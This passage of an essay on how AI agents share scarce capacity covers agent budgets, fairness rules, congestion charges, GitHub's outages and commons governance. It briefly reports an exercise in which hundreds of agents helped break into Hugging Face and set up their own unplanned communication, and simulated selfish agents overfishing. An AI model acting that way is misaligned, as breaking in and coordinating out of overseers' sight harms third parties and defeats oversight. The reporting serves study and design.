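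*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Amazon, that counts agents' calls to the model. Each parent agent lends its children "fuel", measured in calls. The system refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and a child's loan goes back to the parent when the child retires. An agent can't edit its own budget. The researchers wrote the system in Lean, a language that also lets programmers prove theorems about their code, and proved that a tree of agents can't make more calls than its first agent's budget allows.

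The proof covers only one batch of loans, and Eisenach and colleagues say that later loans and returns need a further argument. This gap matters for a system that launches agents repeatedly. If a parent got back a retired child's full loan, including the fuel the child had spent, it could use the same fuel again with one child after another. Calls are also a crude measure, since one call may use a thousand tokens and another a hundred thousand.

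*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) addresses a different kind of runaway tree, in which an agent hands its whole task to a subagent, which hands it to another, and so on without any of them doing the work. Before launching another subagent, a subagent must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the program blocks the launch and instructs it to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each level therefore has less to do than the one above, so the chain must end even without a depth limit. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

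This guarantee is probably weaker than it sounds. A subagent could keep a trivial task, such as checking spelling, and pass on everything else, so a chain might get very long before it ended. The rule also exempts the first agent and any agent that splits its work among parallel subagents, so it wouldn't prevent an agent from launching a hundred copies at once, which is the more likely way to crowd a service. A system that uses the rule still needs a budget.

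### Who counts as one user

A budget that covers a whole tree still doesn't determine how to divide a resource between trees. If each agent gets an equal share, as in the earlier example, someone with one agent gets 10 percent against a rival with nine. Bernstein described the same flaw in Unix, where a user who ran more processes got more processor time. If each principal gets an equal share instead, the first person goes back to 50 percent, however many agents the rival runs. But if the rival opens nine accounts, one for each agent, the service counts ten principals and the first person drops to 10 percent again.

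John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for participants, such false identities are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. In his model, participants know each other only through messages. They can test whether an identity is real by asking it to do something that uses up resources, such as solving a puzzle. But someone with nine times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as nine people. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one machine can take them in turn and pass as any number of people. Accepting newcomers on the word of existing members doesn't solve the problem, because enough false identities can vouch for more.

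An AI company is better placed than the participants in Douceur's model because it can act as the central authority for its own service. It can ask for a payment card or company documents. These checks can be imperfect, as long as they make getting another account more trouble than the extra share is worth. A free website has less information, often little more than the network address each request came from. Agents probably make the problem worse because they can fill in sign-up forms and answer confirmation emails. The same problem affects caps on submissions that people must review.

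When rate limits are set per organisation, as Anthropic's are, a principal also gains nothing by giving each copy its own key, the code a program uses to identify itself. tianpan.co's *The Noisy Neighbor Is You* cites OpenAI's guidance that more keys don't increase an organisation's allowance. To get a larger share, the principal would have to pay for a higher limit or pose as another organisation.

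Teams within an organisation can still disrupt each other's work when they share an account. The post describes a company whose chatbot began failing one afternoon because another team had started summarising several hundred thousand old documents on the same account. A change as small as raising the number of parallel workers from 4 to 40 can cause this. Separate allowances for each team would protect the chatbot, but the organisation would then have to decide how large each should be.

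Equal shares per organisation also ignore size. If a firm with 10,000 employees and a firm with one employee get the same share, the smaller firm gets 10,000 times as much per person. Technical criteria alone can't settle which unit is fair.

### Sharing without waste

Once a service has decided whom to count, it still has to decide what to do when some principals don't want their full share. Engineers commonly use max-min fairness, which gives every principal an equal share and then divides whatever is left unused among those who want more. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and four principals want 10, 30, 50 and 80. Equal shares would be 25 each, but the first principal wants only 10, which leaves 90 for the other three, or 30 each. The final shares are 10, 30, 30 and 30. The last two principals still want more, but the service could give it to them only by taking from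 someone who has no more than they do.

A principal who asks for 80 gets 30 when the service is busy, but all 80 when nobody else is using it. The rule also removes most of the reason to launch extra copies at busy times, as long as the service counts principals rather than agents.

Services usually have to divide more than one resource, such as requests and tokens. Agents that read long documents use many tokens in few requests, while agents that keep checking for updates make many small requests. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a rule for such cases in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). The rule identifies each user's dominant resource, the one of which they take the largest fraction, and equalises those fractions across users.

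In their example, users A and B share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors. The rule lets A run three tasks, which take 12 of the 18 gigabytes, and B run two, which take 6 of the 9 processors. Each user gets two thirds of their dominant resource, and no processors are left over.

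Ghodsi and colleagues proved that users can't gain by exaggerating what their tasks need. Users can still gain by posing as several people, so a better formula for dividing resources doesn't remove the need to know who is asking. If A opened a second account and the rule treated it as another user, A would get about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and B would get about 1.4 instead of 2 (allowing for fractions of a task).

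### A ban on large swarms

The limits described so far all come from companies or engineers. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) calls for a legal one, arguing that "large swarms of agents should be outlawed". Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He worries about misbehaviour that nobody notices, not crowded servers. His main example is an OpenAI exercise with 1,200 agents, about 700 of which helped break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

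A law would set a cap that users couldn't raise themselves and give companies some assurance that their competitors face the same limit. But a threshold of ten would rule out a lot of useful work. Claude Code's default for workflows is already higher, and Davenport himself mentions that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

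A swarm would also be hard to define. OpenAI had meant the 1,200 agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate on their own. A law that counted only agents assigned to work together might not have covered them. If the law counted each swarm separately, a principal could run a hundred swarms of nine. Counting every agent that one principal runs would close that gap, but it would treat a large company like a single person and would again depend on detecting false accounts. The number of agents is also a poor measure of congestion, because ten agents that each send a request every second burden a website more than a hundred that each send one a minute.

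### Idle capacity and the total over all users

Fixed caps leave capacity idle when few people are using a service and fail to prevent overload when many are. The earlier example shows both problems. In that example, N copies on one service produce a total gain of 8N − 0.1N², which is highest at 40 copies. Suppose the platform expects nine owners and therefore allows each of them four copies.

| Owners | Copies without a cap | Total gain without a cap | Copies with a cap of four each | Total gain with the cap |
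|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 160 | 4 | 30.4 |
| Three | 60 | 120 | 12 | 81.6 |
| Nine | 72 | 57.6 | 36 | 158.4 |
| Twenty | 76 | 29 | 76 | 29 |

The cap nearly triples the total gain with nine owners, but with three it does more harm than the overcrowding it prevents. With twenty, it has no effect, because each owner would choose slightly fewer than four copies anyway. Unix systems have this last problem too. *Overload Attacks* warns that a system can run out of processes because many people are logged on, even if none of them has reached their own limit. Similarly, 10,000 people who each run one workflow with 16 agents are all within the default cap, but together they run 160,000 agents.

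The service can fix both weaknesses by limiting the total number of copies and dividing them among the owners present. If it allowed 40 copies in all and shared them equally, a single owner would get 40 and twenty owners would get two each, and the gain would be 160 either way. Only the service can do this, because a program on one user's computer doesn't have a count of the service's other users. The caps in Claude Code and OpenClaw are therefore useful against accidents, but preventing overload requires limits on the servers.

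That leaves resources whose owners cannot count or refuse requests. When an AI company's own servers fetch web pages for its customers' agents, the company could help by limiting the total number of requests it sends to any one site. This limit wouldn't cover agents that fetch pages from their users' own computers, or agents from other companies.

Caps may also reduce the quality of the work. Wang warns that hard limits on how many subagents an agent launches can suppress useful exploration. An agent that tries ten repairs in an isolated copy of a program can't damage the real one, and the tenth repair may work when the others fail. Wang would let agents explore freely in isolation but restrict their authority to take irreversible actions. Exploration still uses computing power, which Wang would limit through separate budgets for computation and concurrency. This objection therefore applies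 more to caps meant to prevent dangerous actions than to caps meant to share capacity.

To measure how much a cap can reduce agents' success, Ye and Tan had agents attempt 70 programming problems twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up six rounds. With the tighter limits, average use fell by 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the number of problems solved fell from 42 (60 percent) to 37 (52.9 percent). The drop in success wasn't statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

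It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the token limit. The average run without the limit used fewer than 50,000 tokens anyway, and the limited agents received regular updates on how much of their budget they had used. The updates, the smaller number of rounds and the prevention of a few extreme runs may each have contributed.

Limits also don't solve the earlier problem of the hospital and the menu, because a service would slow down the hospital's agents and the menu owner's agents equally. Platforms could prioritize work that its owner marks as urgent, but if marking is free, the menu's owner can mark work as urgent too.

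## The case for charging for use and building capacity

If marking work as urgent cost money, the menu's owner would probably let the proofreading wait, while the hospital would pay. The service would only have to set a price, without finding out what either owner's agents were doing or judging which job mattered more.

On this view, running a thousand copies is fine as long as the principal pays for everything they cost, including the delay to other users. A principal who pays that much and still launches another copy expects to gain more than everyone else loses. The launch rule then holds even if neither the agent nor its principal cares about anyone else. The service's operator sets the charge and knows more about the service's queues than any agent does. False accounts also give no advantage if the charge is a flat fee per request, because ten requests cost the same from one account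 as from ten.

Limits on use also do harm. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that protecting one party from harm usually means harming the other. If a cap blocks a principal's hundredth copy, other users get faster answers, but the principal loses whatever that copy would have achieved. The cap applies regardless of which loss is larger, while a charge makes the principal compare them.

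### Roads and subways

The economist Arthur Pigou made the classic argument for charging for use in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In one of his examples, two roads join the same two towns. One is rough but wide enough for everybody, and the other is good but narrow. Drivers crowd onto the narrow road until it is no faster than the rough one. A tax on the narrow road would move some of them to the rough road, where their trip would take no longer than before, and everyone who stayed would travel faster. The right tax, which economists call a congestion charge, equals the value of the delay that one more driver causes the others.

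Frank Knight replied in 1924 that if somebody owned the narrow road, the owner would charge that toll anyway to make money. The owners of AI services can likewise charge for use, but people who own an inbox have no way to charge strangers for sending them email.

William Vickrey extended the argument to services that are crowded only part of the time. In the early 1950s, he proposed that New York's subway charge more at rush hour and on its busiest stretches. A flat fare is too low at rush hour and too high at night, when one more passenger takes a seat that would otherwise stay empty. By the same reasoning, an agent that runs a large job at three in the morning should pay almost nothing extra. Drivers respond to such charges. When Stockholm tried charging cars to enter or leave the inner city in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Traffic rose when the trial ended and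 fell again after the charge returned in 2007.

### How large the charge should be

In the earlier example, a charge of 4 per copy reduces the number of copies under open access from 80 to 40, the number with the highest total gain. Newcomers stop joining at 40 because a copy's net gain after the charge, 8 − 0.1N − 4, reaches zero there. The charge has to equal the harm that one more copy does when 40 are running, which is 4. That harm is 8 when 80 are running, but a charge of 8 would drive everyone away.

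A charge of 4 is too high when a few owners share the service. Owners already count the losses to their own copies, so the charge should cover only the losses to others. With three owners, the best number is 13⅓ copies each. One more copy then takes 0.1 from each of the other owners' 26⅔ copies, so the right charge is about 2.67.

| Owners | Right charge per copy | Copies in all if the charge is 4 | Total gain if the charge is 4 |
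|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Three | 2.67 | 30 | 150 |
| Nine | 3.56 | 36 | 158.4 |
| Open access | 4 | 40 | 160 |

Charging each copy 0.1 for every copy that other owners are running works in all four cases. Owners then stop at 40 copies in total, however many owners there are. An owner who opens a second account pays more, because each account is charged for the other's copies. But separate owners could save money by posing as one, so the service would still need to know who its customers are.

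The charge also leaves the owners worse off unless they get the money back in some form. Without a charge, the three owners make 40 each. With a charge of 2.67, each keeps only 17.8, while the service collects 106.7. If the service returned the money in equal shares, each owner would have 53.3. It can't return the money in proportion to the number of copies each owner runs, because that would cancel the charge. It could also spend the money on capacity.

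### What one more request costs in a queue

A simple queue gives a more realistic idea of how the charge should vary. Suppose a service handles requests one at a time and can handle μ a second. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ a second. Let L be the average number of requests in the system and W the average wait, meaning the time from a request's arrival to its answer.

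A new request finds L others ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ seconds, and so does the new request, which gives W = (L + 1)/μ. (This assumes that the lengths of requests vary in such a way that the one in progress needs, on average, as much more time as a fresh one.) There is a second relation, L = λW. If 80 requests arrive each second and each stays for 0.05 seconds, for example, an average of four are in the system. Putting the two together gives

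W = 1/(μ − λ).

The requests that arrive in one second wait a total of λW = λ/(μ − λ) seconds. As λ rises, this total grows at the rate μ/(μ − λ)², which is the full cost of one more request. The request's own wait accounts for 1/(μ − λ) of that. Subtracting it leaves the wait added to everyone else:

μ/(μ − λ)² − 1/(μ − λ) = λ/(μ − λ)².

Dividing this by the full cost gives λ/μ. The share of the cost that falls on others therefore equals the share of capacity in use. For a service that can handle 100 requests a second:

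| Arrivals per second | Own wait (seconds) | Wait added to others (seconds) | Share borne by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 95 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 95% |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 99% |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 95, a request's own wait grows fourfold, but the harm it does to others grows nineteenfold. An agent that judges congestion by how long its own requests take would therefore badly underestimate how much that harm has grown.

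If each second of waiting costs users a hundredth of a cent, the congestion charge for a million requests should be $20 at 80 arrivals per second and $380 at 95. These figures assume that every other request belongs to somebody else. A principal who sends a quarter of the traffic already bears a quarter of the added delay, and should pay three quarters of the charge. Agents tend to send requests in bursts, which makes queues longer than this formula predicts.

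### When the charge justifies building

As capacity μ rises, the total wait λ/(μ − λ) falls at the rate λ/(μ − λ)², which equals the delay that one more request imposes on others. So in this queue, the right charge for a request equals the value of having the capacity to serve one more request per second, for one second. If the charge is higher than the cost of that capacity, the service should add capacity.

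Suppose the extra capacity costs 0.01 cents per second, or 36 cents an hour. The charge is only 0.002 cents at 80 arrivals, so building would be a waste, but it rises to 0.038 cents at 95, which makes building worthwhile. The break-even point is a little above 90 arrivals. An operator without a charge could still work out the break-even point from its queues, but it would have to guess how much users value their time. Users' willingness to pay a charge is some evidence of that value.

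Building capacity and charging for use also work better together. Suppose the service in the earlier example doubles its capacity, so that each copy takes 0.05 from the others instead of 0.1.

| Owners | Total gain, old capacity, no charge | Old capacity, right charge | Double capacity, no charge | Double capacity, right charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 120 | 160 | 240 | 320 |
| Nine | 57.6 | 160 | 115.2 | 320 |
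| Open access | 0 | 160 | 0 | 320 |

If access is open and there is no charge, doubling the capacity attracts 160 copies instead of 80 and gains nothing. With the charge, doubling the capacity is worthwhile if it costs less than 160. Three owners gain from new capacity even without a charge, so building without charging makes most sense where there are only a few users, all of them large.

### Markets for computer time

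People have sold computer time by auction since at least the 1960s. Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes how users at Harvard bid for hours on a shared machine. They paid in an artificial currency called yen, and more important projects received more of it.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs buy memory, processor time and each other's services, at prices that would reflect what each program's use cost the others. In a companion paper, they suggested auctioning the processor. A program places its bid on an "escalator" that raises the bid the longer the program waits, and the highest bid gets the next slot. Programs with urgent work choose a steep escalator, while those that can wait choose a gentle one and run when the processor is less busy.

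Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues built such a market at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and described it in *Spawn* (1992). Each idle workstation on the network auctioned slices of its time. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Vickrey had shown in 1961 that bidders in such an auction have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. A program could start others on more machines and pay for them out of its own funds, so Spawn had inherited budgets decades before Ye and Tan's. In tests with simulations that split into many independent parts, programs with more funding got more computer time.

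A tree of agents with a fixed income also shrinks when others need the machines. If it receives 12 credits a minute and each machine costs 1 credit a minute, it can run 12 copies. When demand pushes the price to 3 credits, it can run only four. A fixed cap of 12 copies would have let it keep all 12 running while others needed the machines.

### What agents pay for now

AI companies generally bill developers per token, so a hundred copies cost about a hundred times as much as one. This discourages wasteful launches, but the price usually doesn't depend on how busy the service is. In the simple queue, the harm at 95 arrivals was 19 times the harm at 80, yet a flat price would be the same at both levels. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced half-price rates for work that can wait up to a day. These rates are a crude version of Vickrey's off-peak fare, and they give the owner of the menu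 a reason to say that the proofreading can wait.

Flat subscriptions have the opposite effect, because one more copy costs the user nothing until the allowance runs out. If users in the earlier example paid a flat subscription instead of the running cost of 2 per copy, they would launch 100 copies under open access instead of 80, and the total gain would fall from zero to −200.

In 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub moved towards charging by use for its AI assistant, Copilot, telling customers that from June 1 "your Copilot usage will consume GitHub AI Credits". But someone who runs another company's agents and sends the results to GitHub doesn't pay credits for that load, because they aren't using Copilot. GitHub had announced a broader charge in December 2025, a fee of 0.2 cents a minute for coordinating automated jobs on customers' own machines, but postponed it within days after complaints.

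Charges also work only if somebody notices them. The team with the $47,000 loop was paying for every token.

### Paying the wrong party

Payments for tokens go to the company that runs the model. If fifty agents read a volunteer's website all afternoon, that company earns money from every page, while the volunteer gets a larger hosting bill. Pigou's tax would still reduce the crowding if someone other than the volunteer collected it, but only if its size depended on the load on the website, and the token price doesn't depend on that load. If the cost of running a copy fell from 2 to 1 in the earlier example, open access would bring 90 copies instead of 80, although the website's capacity hadn't changed.

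Some websites can now charge crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, for each request. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, began testing a system called pay per crawl in July 2025, in which the website's owner sets the price. If a crawler hasn't agreed to pay, Cloudflare refuses the request with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price. The crawler can try again with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the owner.

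This puts the charge in the right place, but a single price per request won't vary with the load on the website. Charging also depends on recognising the crawler. An agent that controls an ordinary browser on its user's computer looks much like a person, and a website that charged everyone would lose its human readers. So the owners of small free websites, who most need compensation, are among those least able to collect it.

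### GitHub's attempt to build fast enough

GitHub's recent history is a large test of building capacity, mostly without charging for use. Programmers send GitHub their changes to code as commits, and propose adding changes to a project through pull requests. GitHub has traditionally not charged for each commit or pull request. Its GitHub Actions service runs tests and other automated jobs.

*An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) reports that GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to design for thirty times its scale at that time. Vladimir Fedorov, its chief technology officer, said the main driver was a rapid change in how people build software, and that work by agents accelerated sharply in the second half of December 2025.

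GitHub's later figures fit that explanation. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40 percent in September, when they started 110 million, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that total pull requests rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and that agents account for somewhat more than half of the increase. Their true share is probably higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect.

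The outages continued while GitHub was building. GitHub explained the failures of February and March in *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, and GitHub (2026) covered August in its monthly availability report. Together with the April update, they give these causes:

| Date in 2026 | What failed | Cause according to GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Actions | Security rules blocked access to internal storage after a gap in monitoring data |
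| February 9 | Database for logins and user settings | Two popular apps accidentally sent over ten times as many requests, while GitHub was refreshing settings more often |
| March 5 | Actions | A switch to a backup left a database unable to accept changes |
| April 23 | Merging of pull requests | A software fault reversed earlier changes |
| April 27 | Search | Overload, probably from an attack by hijacked computers |
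| August 6 | Actions, for over 10 hours | A routine update briefly removed capacity from a service already near its limit |
| August 17 | Most of the site, for over 7 hours | A traffic peak hit a component that failed to expand, and repeated requests made it worse |
| August 20 | Status reports from Copilot's agent | Outage at a database supplier |
| August 26 | Actions, for nearly 3 hours | A burst of events hit a database near its limit; shared systems hadn't kept up with growth |
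| August 27 | One AI model in Copilot | Fault at the model's supplier |

Half of the ten outages involved overload, and more capacity could hardly have prevented the other five. GitHub's explanations don't single out agents as the cause of any one outage. Agents are linked to the outages through growth in use, which left services with little spare capacity when an update or a burst of traffic arrived. Fedorov (2026), in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, called the first two August outages "capacity failures at their core" and reported that monthly commits had doubled since April, from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion.

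Two engineers disputed that diagnosis. jmason.ie's *GitHub Status* (2026) points out that the component at fault on August 17 failed to expand because of a misconfigured policy, which doesn't quite match Fedorov's account. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who worked on overload protection at Google, argues in a comment quoted in *GitHub Outage* (2026) that no system has infinite capacity. He says the real fault is that GitHub collapses when demand exceeds capacity instead of rejecting the least important requests. A reader who manages hundreds of machines for GitHub jobs asked how the company could possibly decide whose work was least important. Another reader answered that GitHub should first reject requests from people who don't pay.

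GitHub's repairs partly support Forero Cuervo's argument. After August, it planned to limit repeated requests more strictly and to automatically slow incoming jobs when the database shows strain. Better overload protection for its code storage had already let it serve 6.4 percent more traffic and cut the longest delay by 78 percent without buying more machines.

Capacity also grew more slowly than demand. According to Fedorov's post, by August GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and reached the power limits of its own data centres. It was moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but GitHub (2026) reported in June that it had paused the move for about a month after an outage on May 21 and had missed a target. In August, it moved a third of the jobs off one crowded Actions cluster. Peak processor use on one component fell from 98 to 80 percent, and GitHub expected the relief to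 last about three months. If that component behaved like the simple queue, the delay to others from one more request would have dropped from 24.5 seconds to 0.2, but only until demand caught up.

By late October, GitHub had added 4 million cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Over a year, monthly commits had grown sixfold to 7.4 billion. At that rate, commits would outgrow a tenfold expansion in capacity in about 15 months and a thirtyfold one in 23. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight incidents in October, against five in August, although GitHub reports small incidents as well as large ones. It seems very unlikely that the site could have carried this traffic on its 2025 hardware, so the new capacity clearly helped a lot, but it didn't give users a reliable service during the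 year in which demand grew fastest.

### Anthropic replaces git

Some bottlenecks need a new design more than extra machines. Git, the program on which GitHub is built, tracks versions of code and normally gives every user a complete copy of a project's history. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company outgrew Git. The company merged around 2,500 changes a day into its code in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces a chart from the post that shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9.

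Anthropic's automated tests fetched the code about 25 million times a day. A compressed copy was over 25 gigabytes, so copying everything on each fetch would have meant more than 600 petabytes of traffic a day. The company first added capacity in the usual way, and at the peak it ran several hundred internal servers holding duplicates of the code. Then seven people built a replacement called Scion and moved the company onto it in five months, with Claude writing much of Scion's code. Scion is designed for users that are always online, which suits agents, so it doesn't have to give each of them a full copy.

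Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Scion* that Scion needs 200 times less processing power and memory than the duplicate servers. Fetching the code takes seconds instead of minutes, which freed a quarter of the processor capacity that automated testing had used. Newman compares Scion with a similar project at Google that took over four years, though Google's task was harder.

So agents can help build the capacity they use up. But Anthropic was like the single owner in the earlier example. Its own agents caused the congestion and its own staff suffered from it, so it had a strong reason to fix the problem, and it could design for one company's needs. GitHub has to serve millions of customers who work in different ways, and each of them bears only a small part of the congestion they cause.

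### New capacity attracts new load

Anthropic doesn't expect Scion to end the pressure. It calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite" and says that removing each bottleneck immediately leads to more code. Building roads has a similar effect. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) found that driving on major roads in American cities grew about in proportion to the length of road, so new roads didn't relieve congestion.

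The extra traffic has some value, since a service that doubles its capacity and ends up equally slow is still doing twice as much work. But the earlier example suggests that, under open access, this work may not be worth the cost of the new machines. A charge screens out requests that are worth less than the harm they do, so Duranton and Turner's result supports charging and counts against building alone. Charges can also change within minutes, while a data centre takes months or years to build.

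### Who gets outbid

Charging for use ranks requests by what people will pay, which depends on their wealth as well as their need. A bank might pay a dollar to get a trivial report a minute sooner, while a charity with an urgent job can afford only ten cents. The service would handle the bank's request first. The bank's payment doesn't compensate the charity for waiting unless the service passes the money on.

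A service can partly offset the advantage that charging gives richer users by giving everyone a free basic allowance and charging only for use beyond it, or by sharing out the revenue equally. It can also separate priority from wealth altogether, as Harvard did with its yen, by handing out credits that nobody can buy with ordinary money. But then someone has to decide how many credits each person gets, and the problem of false accounts returns, because people can use them to claim the free allowance more than once.

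A low price can also weaken people's existing restraint. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied day-care centres in Israel that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. Principals might treat a token bill the same way and feel free to launch as many copies as they can afford, even though the bill doesn't include the cost to the websites their agents visit.

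## The case for rules made by the users of a resource

Like the Israeli day-care centres, medieval irrigators in Castellón, on Spain's east coast, charged small fines. A farmer who stole water usually paid a few pennies. Yet theft stayed rare, probably because the farmers wrote the rules themselves, chose the officials who enforced them and watched each other.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) used cases like this to answer Hardin. Analysts who accepted Hardin's argument tended to conclude that either the state must control a shared resource or private owners must divide it up. Ostrom replied that many communities had kept their resources productive for centuries without doing either. She wanted to know why these communities had succeeded while others had failed.

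Users often know things that a regulator would struggle to find out. In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error, they had a list of named sites, far enough apart that nets at one didn't block the fish from the next. Each September they draw lots for a starting site, then move one site along every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. Officials could hardly have drawn up that list without fishing there for years. The rota also needs no inspectors, because the fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early and catch anyone who has taken it.

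Outside control can destroy rules that work. Ostrom describes governments that nationalised village forests and then hired too few foresters to enforce the new regulations. The villagers' own limits had lapsed, so anyone could cut wood. A platform that overrides rules its customers have made could do similar damage.

### Sharing water in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia grow vegetables on plots mostly smaller than a hectare, in a climate too dry to grow them without irrigation. In 1435, 84 irrigators who shared two canals met in a monastery and wrote down who had rights to the water, who would maintain the canals and the fine for each offence. Some of their rules were already centuries old, and farmers there still governed their canals in much the same way when Ostrom wrote.

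The rule for sharing water depends on how much there is:

- In years of abundance, farmers take what they need whenever there is water in the canal.
- When water is low, which is the usual condition, they take turns from the head of the canal to its end. Each may take as much as the crops need, but a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round.
- In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first. The canal's elected head, called the syndic, increasingly decides how long each farmer may have water.

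The farmer next in line waits nearby and can easily see what the farmer ahead is doing. Paid guards patrol the canals, and each canal's syndic, who must farm land on it, can lose the post for sharing water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint can take it to a court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals hear the case without lawyers and decide it on the spot, but the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part.

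Castellón had a similar system, and two of its books of fines survive. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, of which about 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Roughly 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so the recorded theft rate was about 0.8 percent. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate was still only 3.2 percent.

Ostrom's explanation is that most farmers will obey a rule as long as they believe most others do. A small fine reminds the offender that cheats get caught and reassures everyone else, without embittering a farmer who stole once to save a crop. Some communities raised the penalty for repeated offences, and Japanese villages occasionally went as far as banishing people. The day-care centres charged the same for a tenth late pickup as for the first, which may be one reason parents treated the fine as a price.

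### Eight principles, applied to agents

Ostrom drew eight design principles from the commons that had lasted longest. Most of them carry over to agents fairly directly.

| Principle | In Valencia | What it would require of agents and their principals |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only owners of irrigated land have rights to water | A list of principals who may use the service, with every agent traceable to one of them |
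| Rules that fit local conditions | Different rules for abundance, low water and drought | Limits on copies that tighten as the service fills up |
| Users can change the rules | Farmers meet every two or three years and elect officials | One vote per principal, so that launching copies doesn't win votes |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Waiting neighbours, and guards whom the farmers pay | A usage log that all members can read, and a monitor they can dismiss |
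| Penalties that start low and rise | A few pennies for an ordinary theft | A warning for the first breach, then a smaller allowance, and finally exclusion |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | The Thursday court | A panel of other principals that can rule within hours |
| Freedom to organise | Irrigators kept the right to make their own rules | A provider that lets customers divide their allowances among themselves |
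| Several layers, in large systems | Each canal runs itself, and the syndics coordinate when water is low | Teams agree within a company, and companies' representatives agree with each other |

Rules made by users are probably easiest to try inside a company, where teams share one account and see each other at work. Suppose six teams adopt Valencia's three regimes. While the company is using less than half of its allowance, any team may launch as many copies as it likes. Above half, the teams take turns to run large jobs. Above 90 percent, they may run only work that customers are waiting for. A team that runs a large job out of turn gets a message the first time, loses its next turn the second time, and needs the other teams' permission for large jobs after that. Under these rules, the team that summarised old documents would have had to wait its turn, and its colleagues' chatbot would probably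 have kept working.

Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and didn't argue that all of them were necessary. Later field studies have mostly supported the list. But nearly all the evidence comes from people who expect to live beside each other for decades, and it is unclear how much of that evidence applies to software that may exist for ten minutes.

### Self-government among language models

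GovSim, the simulation used in *Cooperate or Collapse*, leaves the agents to agree on their own limits. Five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons, so the five can take 10 tons each from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. Two other versions, one with a pasture and one with a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

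A community succeeded if its resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o agents succeeded in 53 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent and Qwen-110B in 20 percent, while most of the other models never did. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these success rates are of less lasting interest than the experiments on how communities succeeded. When the researchers stopped agents running on the four best models from talking to each other, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent more. In another test, a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, and the success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. The others could argue with the newcomer, and sometimes persuaded it, but they couldn't fine it or keep it out.

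*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* tested whether agents running one model could persuade agents running another to cooperate. A lake fished only by GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed after one month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but agreed when the others proposed a limit of 10 tons each. Every run with this mix lasted the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake was empty before persuasion could help, because the agents didn't talk until after the first harvest. Agents that can launch a hundred copies in seconds would likewise need a rule before they start.

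The replication also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish instead of limiting their catch. The mathematics was the same, but nearly all the models now succeeded. Some proposed taking turns, as at Alanya, which none had done in the fishing version. The models may have learned this from text about housework, since people often share chores by rota. A prompt that describes spare capacity as something the agents must maintain together might therefore work better than one that describes it as something to take.

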